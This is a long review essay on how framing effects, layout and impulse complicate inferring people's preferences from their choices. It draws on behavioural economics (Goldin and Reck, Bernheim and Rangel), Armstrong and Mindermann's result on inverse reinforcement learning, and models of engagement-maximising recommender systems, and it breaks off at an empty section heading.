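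These small studies of taste tested only one kind of thinking. Listing reasons for liking a jam is very different from noticing that if 200 out of 600 people survive, 400 die. The experiments give designers a reason not to make users explain their choices of music or posters, but little reason to withhold a second description of the same outcomes from someone choosing a treatment.

There is no good evidence for the bolder claim that people make complex choices better while their minds are busy with something else. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported in *On Making the Right Choice* (2006) that people chose better between cars with many features if a puzzle distracted them before they decided than if they spent the time thinking. Dijksterhuis attributed this to "unconscious thought". In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the test with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction.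 Their meta-analysis suggested that the earlier positive results came from small, unreliable studies. These findings don't show that conscious thought leads to better choices either.

### A model can beat the person it copies

There is a more surprising argument for training on unaided judgements, which is that a system can learn from a person's judgements and then outperform that person. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Independent diagnoses were available for all 861 patients. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which predicts the judgement from a weighted sum of the scores:

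predicted judgement = *a* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁

Here *x*₁ to *x*₁₁ are the patient's scores, and the weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₁ describe how much each score influenced that clinician. Goldberg then gave new cases to both the clinicians and their models. According to Kahneman and Klein, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

The models' only advantage was consistency, since they used no information that the clinicians lacked. A clinician may judge the same profile differently from one day to the next, while a formula always gives the same answer. Kahneman and Klein report that a large 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth strongly supported both the effect and this explanation.

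However, the gain can be small. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared several ways of predicting the diagnoses in Goldberg's data:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The average clinician | 0.28 |
| A model of the clinician | 0.31 |
| A model that weights all the scores equally | 0.34 |
| A model fitted to the actual diagnoses | 0.46 |

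The biggest improvement came from predicting patients' actual diagnoses instead of the clinicians' judgments. When the true outcome is on record, copying human judgments wastes that information. Preferences are harder to predict because there is no independent record to check them against.

The argument also works only for errors that vary from one judgement to the next. Suppose that *v* is what people would answer on reflection, *b* is the influence of the frame and *eᵢ* is the random error in answer *i*. Each recorded answer and the average of *n* such answers are then:

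*yᵢ* = *v* + *b* + *eᵢ*

average = *v* + *b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *eₙ*) / *n*

If the random errors are independent and average zero, the last term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, at a rate of 1/√*n*. The frame *b* is the same in every answer, so it doesn't shrink.

In the disease problem, suppose that 47% of people would want the certain programme on reflection, which is halfway between the two recorded shares. A system given only answers to the "saved" version would estimate that 72% want it, so *b* is 25 percentage points. With 100 answers, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. With 10,000 answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.45 points, but the estimate would still be 25 points too high.

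Mixing the two versions equally in the training data would remove the error in this example, but only because the reflective share was assumed to be exactly halfway between the shares for the two versions. If the reflective share were 72%, mixing would introduce an error of 25 points where there had been none.

A shared frame doesn't always matter. If a flattering label raises the rating of every film by half a star, the ranking stays the same. Correlations like those in Dawes's comparison are also unaffected by a constant shift, so Goldberg's method could not have detected one. The frame is a problem when it favours some options over others, as "saved" favours the certain programme over the gamble.

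### What would an ideal adviser say?

Defenders of reflection need an account of what good reflection would look like. The philosopher Peter Railton gave a well-known one in *Moral Realism* (1986), where he argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

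The ideal Lonnie knows everything, so he would have no use for a guidebook, but he can see that the actual Lonnie needs one. His advice is therefore based on the actual Lonnie's needs rather than his own. The same general idea has reached public policy. *Informed Preference Consequentialism* argues that Sunstein and Richard Thaler's proposals to nudge people towards better choices implicitly treat welfare as the satisfaction of informed or rational preferences.

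David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no one could know everything such an adviser needs to know. To compare a quiet religious life with a life of travel, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of living the quiet life may be never having known anything else. If the adviser tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones will change how the later ones feel. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear how to recall them all for a fair comparison. Sobel also worried that someone who knew so much might view an ordinary life with the horror people feel at the thought of severe brain damage.

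Connie Rosati raised a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Taking in that much information could change someone's character, so the adviser might have different concerns from the person who needs the advice. That person could reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should count.

These objections are serious for choices between whole ways of life. They are weaker against the modest idealisation in Lonnie's case, where he needs only to learn that he is dehydrated. Correcting a framing effect seems to require even less, since the person just has to see the other description.

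Infante and colleagues argue that even perfect reasoning would not be enough to remove the influence of how options are displayed. In their example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently, the cake or the fruit. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. If everything SuperReasoner knows about health and pleasure still leaves the cake and the fruit unranked, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one at the front, as Joe would. They accept that some cases are clear, such as a household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, because those options, unlike cake and fruit, differ only in price.

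One possible reply, proposed by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, is to start the ideal reasoning from what currently matters to the person. Sugden answers that what matters to someone may also change with the context, because people give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about. Collins describes the resulting circularity in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. If a man's judgement of what would make him better off depends on how an adviser presents the risks and benefits, the adviser can't use that judgement to decide how to present them.

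People may also reach different conclusions on reflection depending on where they start and who guides them. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a foundation of expected utility theory, broke one of them when he first saw the Allais paradox. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes on 100 numbered lottery tickets. In each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble he chose, so he decided to ignore them. This reassured him that his axiom was sound, but his reflection relied on a new frame that suited his theory. There are also arguments for breaking the axiom, and Slovic and Tversky's participants found one of them more convincing than the argument for following it.

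To test whether the way people are asked to reconsider a choice affects their answer, a designer can vary the order and the arguments, and remove hints about which answer the experimenter prefers. If people mostly reach the same answer, it is a better guide for the system than their first reaction. If their answers depend on how they were asked to reconsider, following one group's answer means trusting whoever designed that process, and the designer has little reason to override the quick choice.

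## Can preferences be inferred from choices that conflict?

Preferences can be inferred from conflicting choices, but only with assumptions beyond the choices themselves. A system built from a log of past choices has to infer what people wanted from what they did. When a person's choice changes with the wording of the options, at least two preferences fit the log equally well, and the builder needs another reason to pick one.

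### Keeping the frame in the record

Economists traditionally describe behaviour with a choice function *c*(*A*), which names the option a person picks from each menu *A*. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add the frame and write *c*(*A*, *f*). For them, a frame is anything observable that affects the choice but would not matter in a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of a list or the choice of a default. For a student who follows the wording in the disease problem:

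*c*({certain, gamble}, "saved") = certain

*c*({certain, gamble}, "die") = gamble

If the log leaves out *f*, all that remains is that she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, which looks like indifference.

People whose choices conflict can still have strong preferences. Suppose a shopper reads down a list and takes the first item that is good enough. Over many orderings she will take every acceptable item at some point, so she seems not to care which one she gets, even though she may like some much more than others. A shop that wanted to help her would put the items she likes most at the top.

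In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, advertising hides even more about a person's preferences. She picks the product with the highest value of liking multiplied by number of advertisements. Suppose she likes one product at 6 and another at 2. She picks the first when each has one advertisement (6 to 2), but switches to the second when it has four and the first still has one (8 to 6). Enough advertising can make her pick any product, so an observer can't infer anything about her tastes from a log that omits the advertisement counts. An observer who had the counts and knew her rule could find the point where she switches (three advertisements to one) and conclude that she likes the first product three times as much.

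Recording the frame helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as a frame. A person who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not showing a framing effect, because the season is a good reason to choose differently.

### Ranking only what never conflicts

The most cautious way to use conflicting choices is to keep only the rankings on which they agree. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking option *x* above option *y* only if, in every setting the analyst admits as evidence, the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

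Suppose a woman can choose between saving 200 people for sure, saving 250 for sure, and a one-third chance of saving all 600. In the "saved" wording she prefers either sure programme to the gamble, and in the "die" wording she prefers the gamble to either. She never takes 200 when she could have 250, so the rule ranks 250 above 200, but it doesn't rank either against the gamble.

The rule has two attractive properties. Its rankings never form a cycle, so an adviser who follows it can't lead someone from *x* to *y* to *z* and back to *x*, calling each move an improvement. It also never ranks anything on a menu above an option that the person picked from that menu in an admitted setting. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this second property can rank a pair that this one leaves unranked.

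The gaps can be large because a single contrary choice removes a ranking. If a patient picks surgery under 99 descriptions and radiation under one, the rule leaves the two treatments unranked. Adding descriptions can only remove rankings, so a company that kept testing new wordings would have fewer and fewer rankings to use.

An analyst can recover some rankings by excluding choices made in certain settings, such as those that confuse or manipulate the chooser. But the justification for excluding them has to come from outside the record of choices. Bernheim and Rangel note that when someone becomes impatient as a reward gets close, some people would discard the later choice as a lapse of self-control, while others would discard the earlier one because they think nobody properly appreciates a reward from a distance.

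### Estimating preferences from two groups

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires the same person's choices in several settings, but most logs record each person's choices in only one. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018; final version published 2020) shows how to learn something about a group's preferences when each member chooses only once.

Suppose 70% of people choose A when the frame favours A, and 40% choose A when the frame favours B. The method makes four assumptions:

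1. The frame affects what people choose but not what they prefer.
2. Which frame a person sees has nothing to do with the person, as when a computer assigns frames at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
4. Nobody moves against the frame, by choosing A only when the frame favours B.

The 40% who choose A against the frame would also choose it with the frame's help, so 40% of people always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 30% who choose B when the frame favours A always choose B. The remaining 30% follow the frame. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is:

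40 / (40 + 30) ≈ 57%

For everyone, the answer depends on the unknown share *s* of frame-followers who prefer A:

share of everyone who prefers A = 40% + 30% × *s*

The share of people who prefer A is 40% if none of those who follow the frame prefer it and 70% if they all do. Among people who choose the same option under either frame, 57% prefer A. To apply that share to everyone, we have to assume that following the frame is unrelated to what a person prefers, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. This assumption often fails. If sticking with a default saves effort, the people who override it will tend to be those who care most, and people who want A may care more than people who want B.

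Without the fourth assumption, the same figures are compatible with between 10% and 100% of people preferring A, although at least 57% of consistent choosers would still prefer it. In the original disease problem, the method implies that 44% of consistent choosers prefer the certain programme (22 out of 22 + 28), and that between 22% and 72% of all people do. But 7% of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students went against the usual pattern, so this range may be too narrow.

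Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in 1998. Under the old rules new employees had to sign up, and 49% did. Under the new rules the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and 86% stayed in. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, and 78% of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for all employees depends on what else the analyst assumes:

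| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35% to 100% |
| All four | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and followers have the same preferences as consistent employees | 78% |
| All four, and followers have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| All four, and employees follow the default when little is at stake for them | 69% |

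The range in the second row is the safest useful answer. The 78% figure is probably too high, because the groups that the default swayed least, such as the better paid, were also keener to enrol.

The first assumption would fail if employees read automatic enrolment as advice from the firm and changed their preferences as a result. Goldin and Reck think this unlikely, because existing employees did not move their contributions to the new default rate. The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake in both frames. Someone who always declines because she gives too little weight to her old age, for example, would be counted as preferring not to save. It is somewhat reassuring that groups whose members tended to leave within two years were less keen to enrol, which makes sense because the employer's contributions became theirs only after two years.

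### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

Without the third assumption, or something like it, even a perfect record of a person's behaviour would reveal nothing about her preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which software is used to infer a person's goals from her actions.

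They split a person into a reward function *R*, which describes what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. Together these produce her policy π, meaning what she does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The observer knows π and wants *R*, but many pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same π. Here are five accounts of the student who picks the certain programme in the "saved" wording and the gamble in the "die" wording:

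| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The certain programme | Well, except when the wording mentions deaths |
| The gamble | Well, except when the wording mentions survivors |
| The certain programme in one wording, the gamble in the other | Perfectly |
| The gamble in the first wording, the certain programme in the second | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing | Each wording triggers a fixed response |

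All five fit everything she does. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict her every action. Any reward function will fit, since we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces her actual behaviour. Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is another action, and using it means assuming that she knows what she wants and reports it accurately.

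When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account has to reproduce the student's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last three accounts in the table are almost as short as that description, and "She wants whatever she does", for example, adds only about one line.

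A sensible account has to add much more, such as how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of those buyers would have to include that difference. Choosing the simplest account therefore tends to favour absurd accounts over sensible ones. It also gives almost no reason to prefer a sensible account to its exact opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and always chooses what they want least, because the opposite is only two minus signs longer.

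The argument about opposites is a proof, provided the programming language is reasonable, but the claim that sensible accounts are longer is only a plausible conjecture. Nobody seriously believes that the student always picks what she wants least. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can dismiss such accounts only because they share "normative assumptions" about what humans want and how rational they are, which they did not learn from behaviour alone. Goldin and Reck's third assumption is normative in this sense, since it rules out people who consistently choose what they don't want. It doesn't decide between the first two accounts of the student, and that is the dispute that matters for framing.

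### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists try to settle such disputes by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on with full information and attention, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and object that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Behavioural economists don't believe this literally, but the method works only if people have some underlying capacity for consistent judgement.

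In one field experiment, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same time of day. Psychologists can explain this by saying that hungry people pay more attention to how filling a snack is. That explanation includes no true preference between an apple and a Mars bar, and no correct amount of attention to pay to hunger.

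The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended a version of purification, replied that economists can find out what matters to people without imagining an agent inside them. Using their example of Joe and the cafeteria display, he argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance evidently matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets. Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias.

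In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered that Joe's regrets depend on where he is. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to take the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted the fruit just as much. They also doubt that unbiased experiments are possible. Asking people to choose between two options and asking them to price each one can produce opposite rankings, and neither method is obviously the biased one.

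Hausman is more convincing when a person's regrets mostly point the same way. If Joe regretted cake both in the cafeteria and at the mirror, and hardly ever regretted fruit, it would be unreasonable to insist that he had no preference. A researcher could check this by asking him at different times and after both kinds of choice. If his regrets also depend on the setting, Infante and colleagues are right that treating one set of regrets as the real Joe's adds nothing to the evidence.

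A later article, *The econ within or the econ above*, tries to keep purification without assuming an inner rational agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, an economist can describe a coherent set of preferences without claiming that a flawless reasoner exists inside the person. But coherence alone doesn't determine which preference to give up. Someone who values a coffee mug more highly once she owns it could become coherent by settling on either valuation.

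### When is a choice improvable?

Recent work addresses the narrower question of how to tell when a particular choice is unreliable evidence of a person's preferences. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026), Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would have chosen differently. The term doesn't imply that the chooser is at fault, since a mental shortcut may be sensible for someone with limited time and still lead to a worse option.

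They compared three tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In a typical task, people chose between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30, which is worth $15 on average. The certain amount was $1 below the gamble's average in half the tasks and $1 above it in the other half, so someone who maximised the average would take the certain amount half the time. In the main experiment's simpler tasks, people took it 74% of the time. The question was whether this caution over small sums is a preference or an error.

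- **Checking understanding.** People filled in a table of the chances and payments for each option. They made mistakes in 11% of the tables, but those who understood the task were more cautious (75% took the certain amount) than those who did not (67%). This test gives no reason to call the caution an error.
- **Asking about confidence.** People rated how confident they were in each choice. Low confidence was associated with a lack of caution, so this test suggests that taking the gamble is the error.
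- **Matching patterns.** People also faced similar tasks without any risk, such as choosing between $14 and an amount written as 0.5 × $30. These have a right answer. Many people showed the same caution here, which suggests that the caution is an error in the risky tasks too.

The last two tests contradict each other, and neither proved very reliable. People often reported low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly or because they liked the options about equally, not because they thought they had chosen poorly. Some people mistakenly thought the riskless tasks involved risk, and most of the matching pattern disappeared among those who did not make this mistake. Checking people's understanding was more reliable, but it missed many plainly wrong choices in the riskless tasks.

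The first method could easily be applied to framing, though these experiments didn't test it. A researcher could ask people who have read "200 people will be saved" how many will die. Anyone who doesn't answer 400 has misunderstood the problem, and a system would have good reason to discount that person's choice. Someone who answers correctly would pass the test even if her choice still changes with the wording. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that facts could ever prove such a person's aims wrong. If someone knows everything about the health risks of sugary drinks and thinks the pleasure is worth it, an observer can disagree with her but has no further evidence to show her.

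Each of these methods needs more data than a log of choices under a single wording, along with an assumption that the data can't supply:

| Method | Extra data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only what never conflicts | The same person's choices in several settings | Which settings count as evidence |
| Comparing two groups | Choices by similar groups under each wording | Consistent choices reveal preferences, and nobody moves against the frame |
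| Extending the result to everyone | Pay, age and other traits linked to following the frame | Followers want the same things as similar people who are consistent |
| Purifying preferences | Choices or regrets under better conditions | Which conditions are better, and what counts as an error |
| Checking understanding | Answers to questions about the options | Which facts a chooser needs to know |
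| Asking about confidence | A rating for each choice | Low confidence means that the person doubts the choice itself |
| Matching patterns | Similar tasks with a right answer | The same cause produces both patterns |

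## What do recommender systems learn from quick choices?

A recommender system learns what people do when they choose quickly from the lists it shows them. This can differ from what they would want on reflection, partly because the layout favours some items and partly because people scrolling through a feed often act on impulse.

### The recommendation loop

Most feeds run on the same cycle:

1. The system displays a few items from a very large pool, in some order.
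2. It records the user's engagement with them.
3. It fits a model that predicts engagement from features of the user and the item.
4. It ranks new items by predicted engagement, and the user's next choices come mostly from the top of that ranking.

Each round of data depends on the round before, because a recommender's suggestions influence the choices it later learns from. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, cite a 2015 estimate that Netflix's recommender influences about 80% of the hours people stream, so most of Netflix's viewing data records responses to its own suggestions. The recommender also keeps changing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a 60-day experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers that compared the recommender as it stood at the start with the version Netflix kept updating. A log covering a few months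 can therefore mix responses to many slightly different systems.

Engagement measures also combine very different kinds of behaviour. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) discuss a formula that The New York Times obtained from TikTok in 2021, which ranked videos by a weighted combination of predicted likes, comments and playing time. Writing a comment takes some thought, unlike letting a video run, but the formula doesn't seem to have accounted for this difference.

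### Layout as a frame

The order of a list can affect choices much as wording does. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts. Each screenshot held ten posts, and the researchers rotated their order so that different people saw the same post at different ranks. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they wanted to read.

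A post in the bottom half of the feed had about 40% lower odds of being selected than the same post at the top, so moving it to the top raised its odds by about 67% (1 / 0.6). If a participant had earlier stated an interest in the post's topic, the odds rose by only about 40%. Yet just 4.6% of participants said that position had influenced them, and position made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the posts were.

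The top position received 628 selections and the bottom position received 426, although the same posts had appeared in both. A model that ignored position would treat the top posts as about 47% more appealing and keep them at the top, where they would get even more clicks. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with an online music market, in which showing rankings and download counts made the songs' popularity more unequal and harder to predict.

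Position is a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's sense. Most interface features are looser cases than the disease problem, however, because they change something besides the description:

| Feature | How it acts like a frame | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a list | Draws attention to some items first | Lower items take longer to reach, and users may read a high rank as a recommendation |
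| Thumbnail | Presents one side of a video, as "75% lean" does for beef | Two thumbnails can reveal different facts about the video |
| Autoplay | Makes watching more the default | Stopping now takes an action and continuing doesn't |
| Preselected option | Makes one choice the default | Switching takes effort, and users may read the default as advice |
| Displayed rating | Gives the user a number to start from | The rating may carry real information about quality |

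Displaying predicted ratings can distort the data a recommender system learns from. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people's own ratings moved towards a predicted rating on the screen. If a site predicts four stars and displays the prediction, it will tend to collect ratings closer to four, and its predictions will look more accurate than they are.

Lukoff, Liao and colleagues surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) and found that autoplay and recommendations mainly reduced people's sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. This is a reason to doubt that everything in a viewing log reflects what the viewer wanted, although people can feel less in control without regretting what they watched.

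### A model with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how impulse affects a feed. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Like the host, the platform in their model aims to make people happy, but it can observe only how long users stay.

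Each user has a reflective self, which thinks ahead, and an impulsive self, which only reacts to the item on the screen. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it, which is how the model represents diminishing returns.
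- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one wastes time worth *W*. Adding the two parts gives:

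average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table applies the formulas to some invented numbers, with *W* = 1:

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
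| More moreish | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 2 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Padded out | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Better | 2.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 21 |

Very moreish content nearly doubles the length of a session but removes 90% of its benefit. Better content doubles both the length and the benefit. A platform that measures only items per session can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits, a familiar pattern among heavy users who delete their accounts.

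Content can also keep people longer without hooking them, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. The "padded out" row is an example. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when maximising engagement leaves users worse off than they could have been, the content, compared with what would be best for them, must be either more moreish or longer-lasting but less valuable per item.

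Content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, and *q* stays at 0.9. The user is then best off when *p* is about 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items and a net benefit of 14.7. Engagement peaks when *p* is about 0.95, with sessions of nearly 30 items and no net benefit. The user's net benefit therefore rises with session length up to about 12 items and then falls.

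Engagement is a good guide to what benefits users when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, under these conditions, there is a limit to how much users lose when a platform maximises engagement. If moreishness (*p*) never exceeds 0.05, value (*v*) is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best content for the user would produce sessions of 10 items, the user loses at most about 1.1 out of a benefit of roughly 10. A library of recipes or repair guides might nearly meet these conditions, though padding would still be a risk.

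In the model, autoplay raises *p* and a reminder to take a break lowers it. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A platform can also check whether longer sessions come with fewer visits, since people who expect to get stuck will stay away. Offering more thumbnails gives the reflective self a better choice but creates more chances to hook the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of hooking the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten.

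The model's results depend heavily on whose preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones and assume that the extra items are worth nothing. In the "very moreish" row, the user watches nine extra items. If each gave her even one unit of enjoyment, it would be worth the time it took, and the loss would disappear. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no record of behaviour can supply a normative assumption like the one Kleinberg and colleagues make. Their assumption has some outside support, since people whom researchers induced to give up social media did not become less happy on average, and some became happier.

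Simulations in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) produced a similar pattern. An engagement-maximising recommender drove users into compulsive use when they found most of the content addictive, while users who found little of it addictive gradually left. Because the users were simulated, these results depend on assumptions about habit and don't show how common the problem is.

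Engagement can mislead even when nobody is impulsive. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always take the best option available, which may be to leave. Everyone quite likes popular items, while a few people love niche items and the rest dislike them. Users shown two popular items pick one about 84% of the time. A click counts the same whether the user is mildly pleased or delighted, and users who love niche items can't pick them more than 100% of the time, so when those users are rare, a platform that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item. If a patient platform instead showed one item of each kind at first and adapted to the response, engagement would fall by about 0.1% and users' benefit would rise by about 53%.

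### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. use the term "inversion problem" for cases where the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behaviour. To infer the mental state from the behaviour, a designer needs a theory of how the first produces the second.

Interpreting clicks is like interpreting sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, but converting that time into a distance requires physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. More echoes wouldn't make up for not knowing the speed. Similarly, more clicks help a system predict clicks, but they don't reveal how many came from habit or haste.

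Training data sometimes lack the information needed to apply the theory. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but Kleinberg et al. knew of no software trained on doctors' judgements that took fatigue into account. The training data typically didn't record how long the doctor had been working.

Position bias is an inversion problem that engineers have partly solved. Eye-tracking studies found that people look at the top search results first and often stop early. Engineers used this finding to improve ranking algorithms by correcting for the extra clicks a result gets just for being near the top. They could do this with a good estimate of that one distortion, without a complete theory of how searchers think.

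Impulse is harder to correct for. Agan and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Suppose people favour gossip over news by 6 percentage points in their clicks and 4 points in their comments, and clicks score 3 and comments 2 in a survey of how automatic each behaviour is. A straight line through these points reaches zero when the score is zero, so the whole preference for gossip would be due to impulse. But if the preference levels off at 3 points as the score falls, half of the preference seen in clicks would remain after careful thought. The data don't cover fully deliberate choices, so choosing between these two possibilities requires a psychological theory.

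A platform can also ask people to predict how much they will like something. Chen and colleagues studied 551 such predictions, made by 277 members of the film-rating site MovieLens about films they hadn't seen. The predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the members' later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. People evidently knew things about their own tastes that the site's data lacked, although the trained recommenders were about as good at ranking one member's films. One problem with building a ranking on such answers is that members ignored 98.8% of the prompts.

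### Rushed and unrushed film choices

Agan and colleagues tested whether people favour their own group more when they choose quickly, and whether algorithms trained on those quick choices also show more of this bias. Earlier research had found more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones.

Participants chose four of 42 films and would receive a link to watch one of their choices. Each film came with a genuine review and the name of a person recommending it, such as "Amanda A." The names suggested a particular race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to films at random, so the films recommended by a participant's own group were no better on average than the rest. The researchers told some participants that they had five minutes and that this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had 15 minutes and that this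 was plenty, and showed them a clock counting in minutes.

The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. Both were random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and both used ten inputs, including the film's rating, whether it was in the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of the participant and the recommender. Each algorithm learned from 70% of the participants in its condition and then ranked films for the remaining 30% from both conditions. The table gives the advantage that a recommendation from the participant's own group enjoyed:

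| Experiment | Condition | Advantage in people's choices | Advantage in the algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (981 people, racially representative of the US) | Unrushed | 1.4 percentage points | About 1 place |
| 1 | Rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| 2 (753 white men) | Unrushed | 0.8 percentage points, not significant | 1.9 places |
| 2 | Rushed | 0.5 percentage points, not significant | 3.3 places |

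In the first experiment, rushing participants roughly doubled their favouritism toward their in-group. Unrushed participants chose 17.8% of the out-group recommendations they saw, and the rate for in-group recommendations was 1.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 8%. For rushed participants, the relative increase was about 18%.

Ranking can magnify a small gap like this. If films differ only in who recommends them, and people choose 18% of the out-group films and 21% of the own-group films, an algorithm that sorts by predicted choices will put every own-group film above every out-group film. In the experiment, other inputs such as genre also affected the order, so the two groups of films were only partly separated.

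The second experiment is less convincing. Haste didn't increase favouritism in people's choices, yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group films higher than the other algorithm did. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm averages away much of the noise in individual choices, so its rankings can reveal a bias that isn't detectable in the choices themselves. They can, but an algorithm can also learn a chance pattern from its training data and apply it to every film it ranks, so a significant gap in one trained algorithm's rankings is weaker evidence than it looks. The rushed condition also made people anxious (one called the timer "kind of scary"), so any effect may come from stress as much as speed.

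A planned trial from the same team, registered as Agan's *Automating Automaticity* (2025), may provide a better test. It would repeat the experiment with 1,600 white men who each choose five films. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results. According to the registration, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the conditions of 2.1 percentage points or more. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so even the larger study might miss an effect of that size.

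### The Facebook audits

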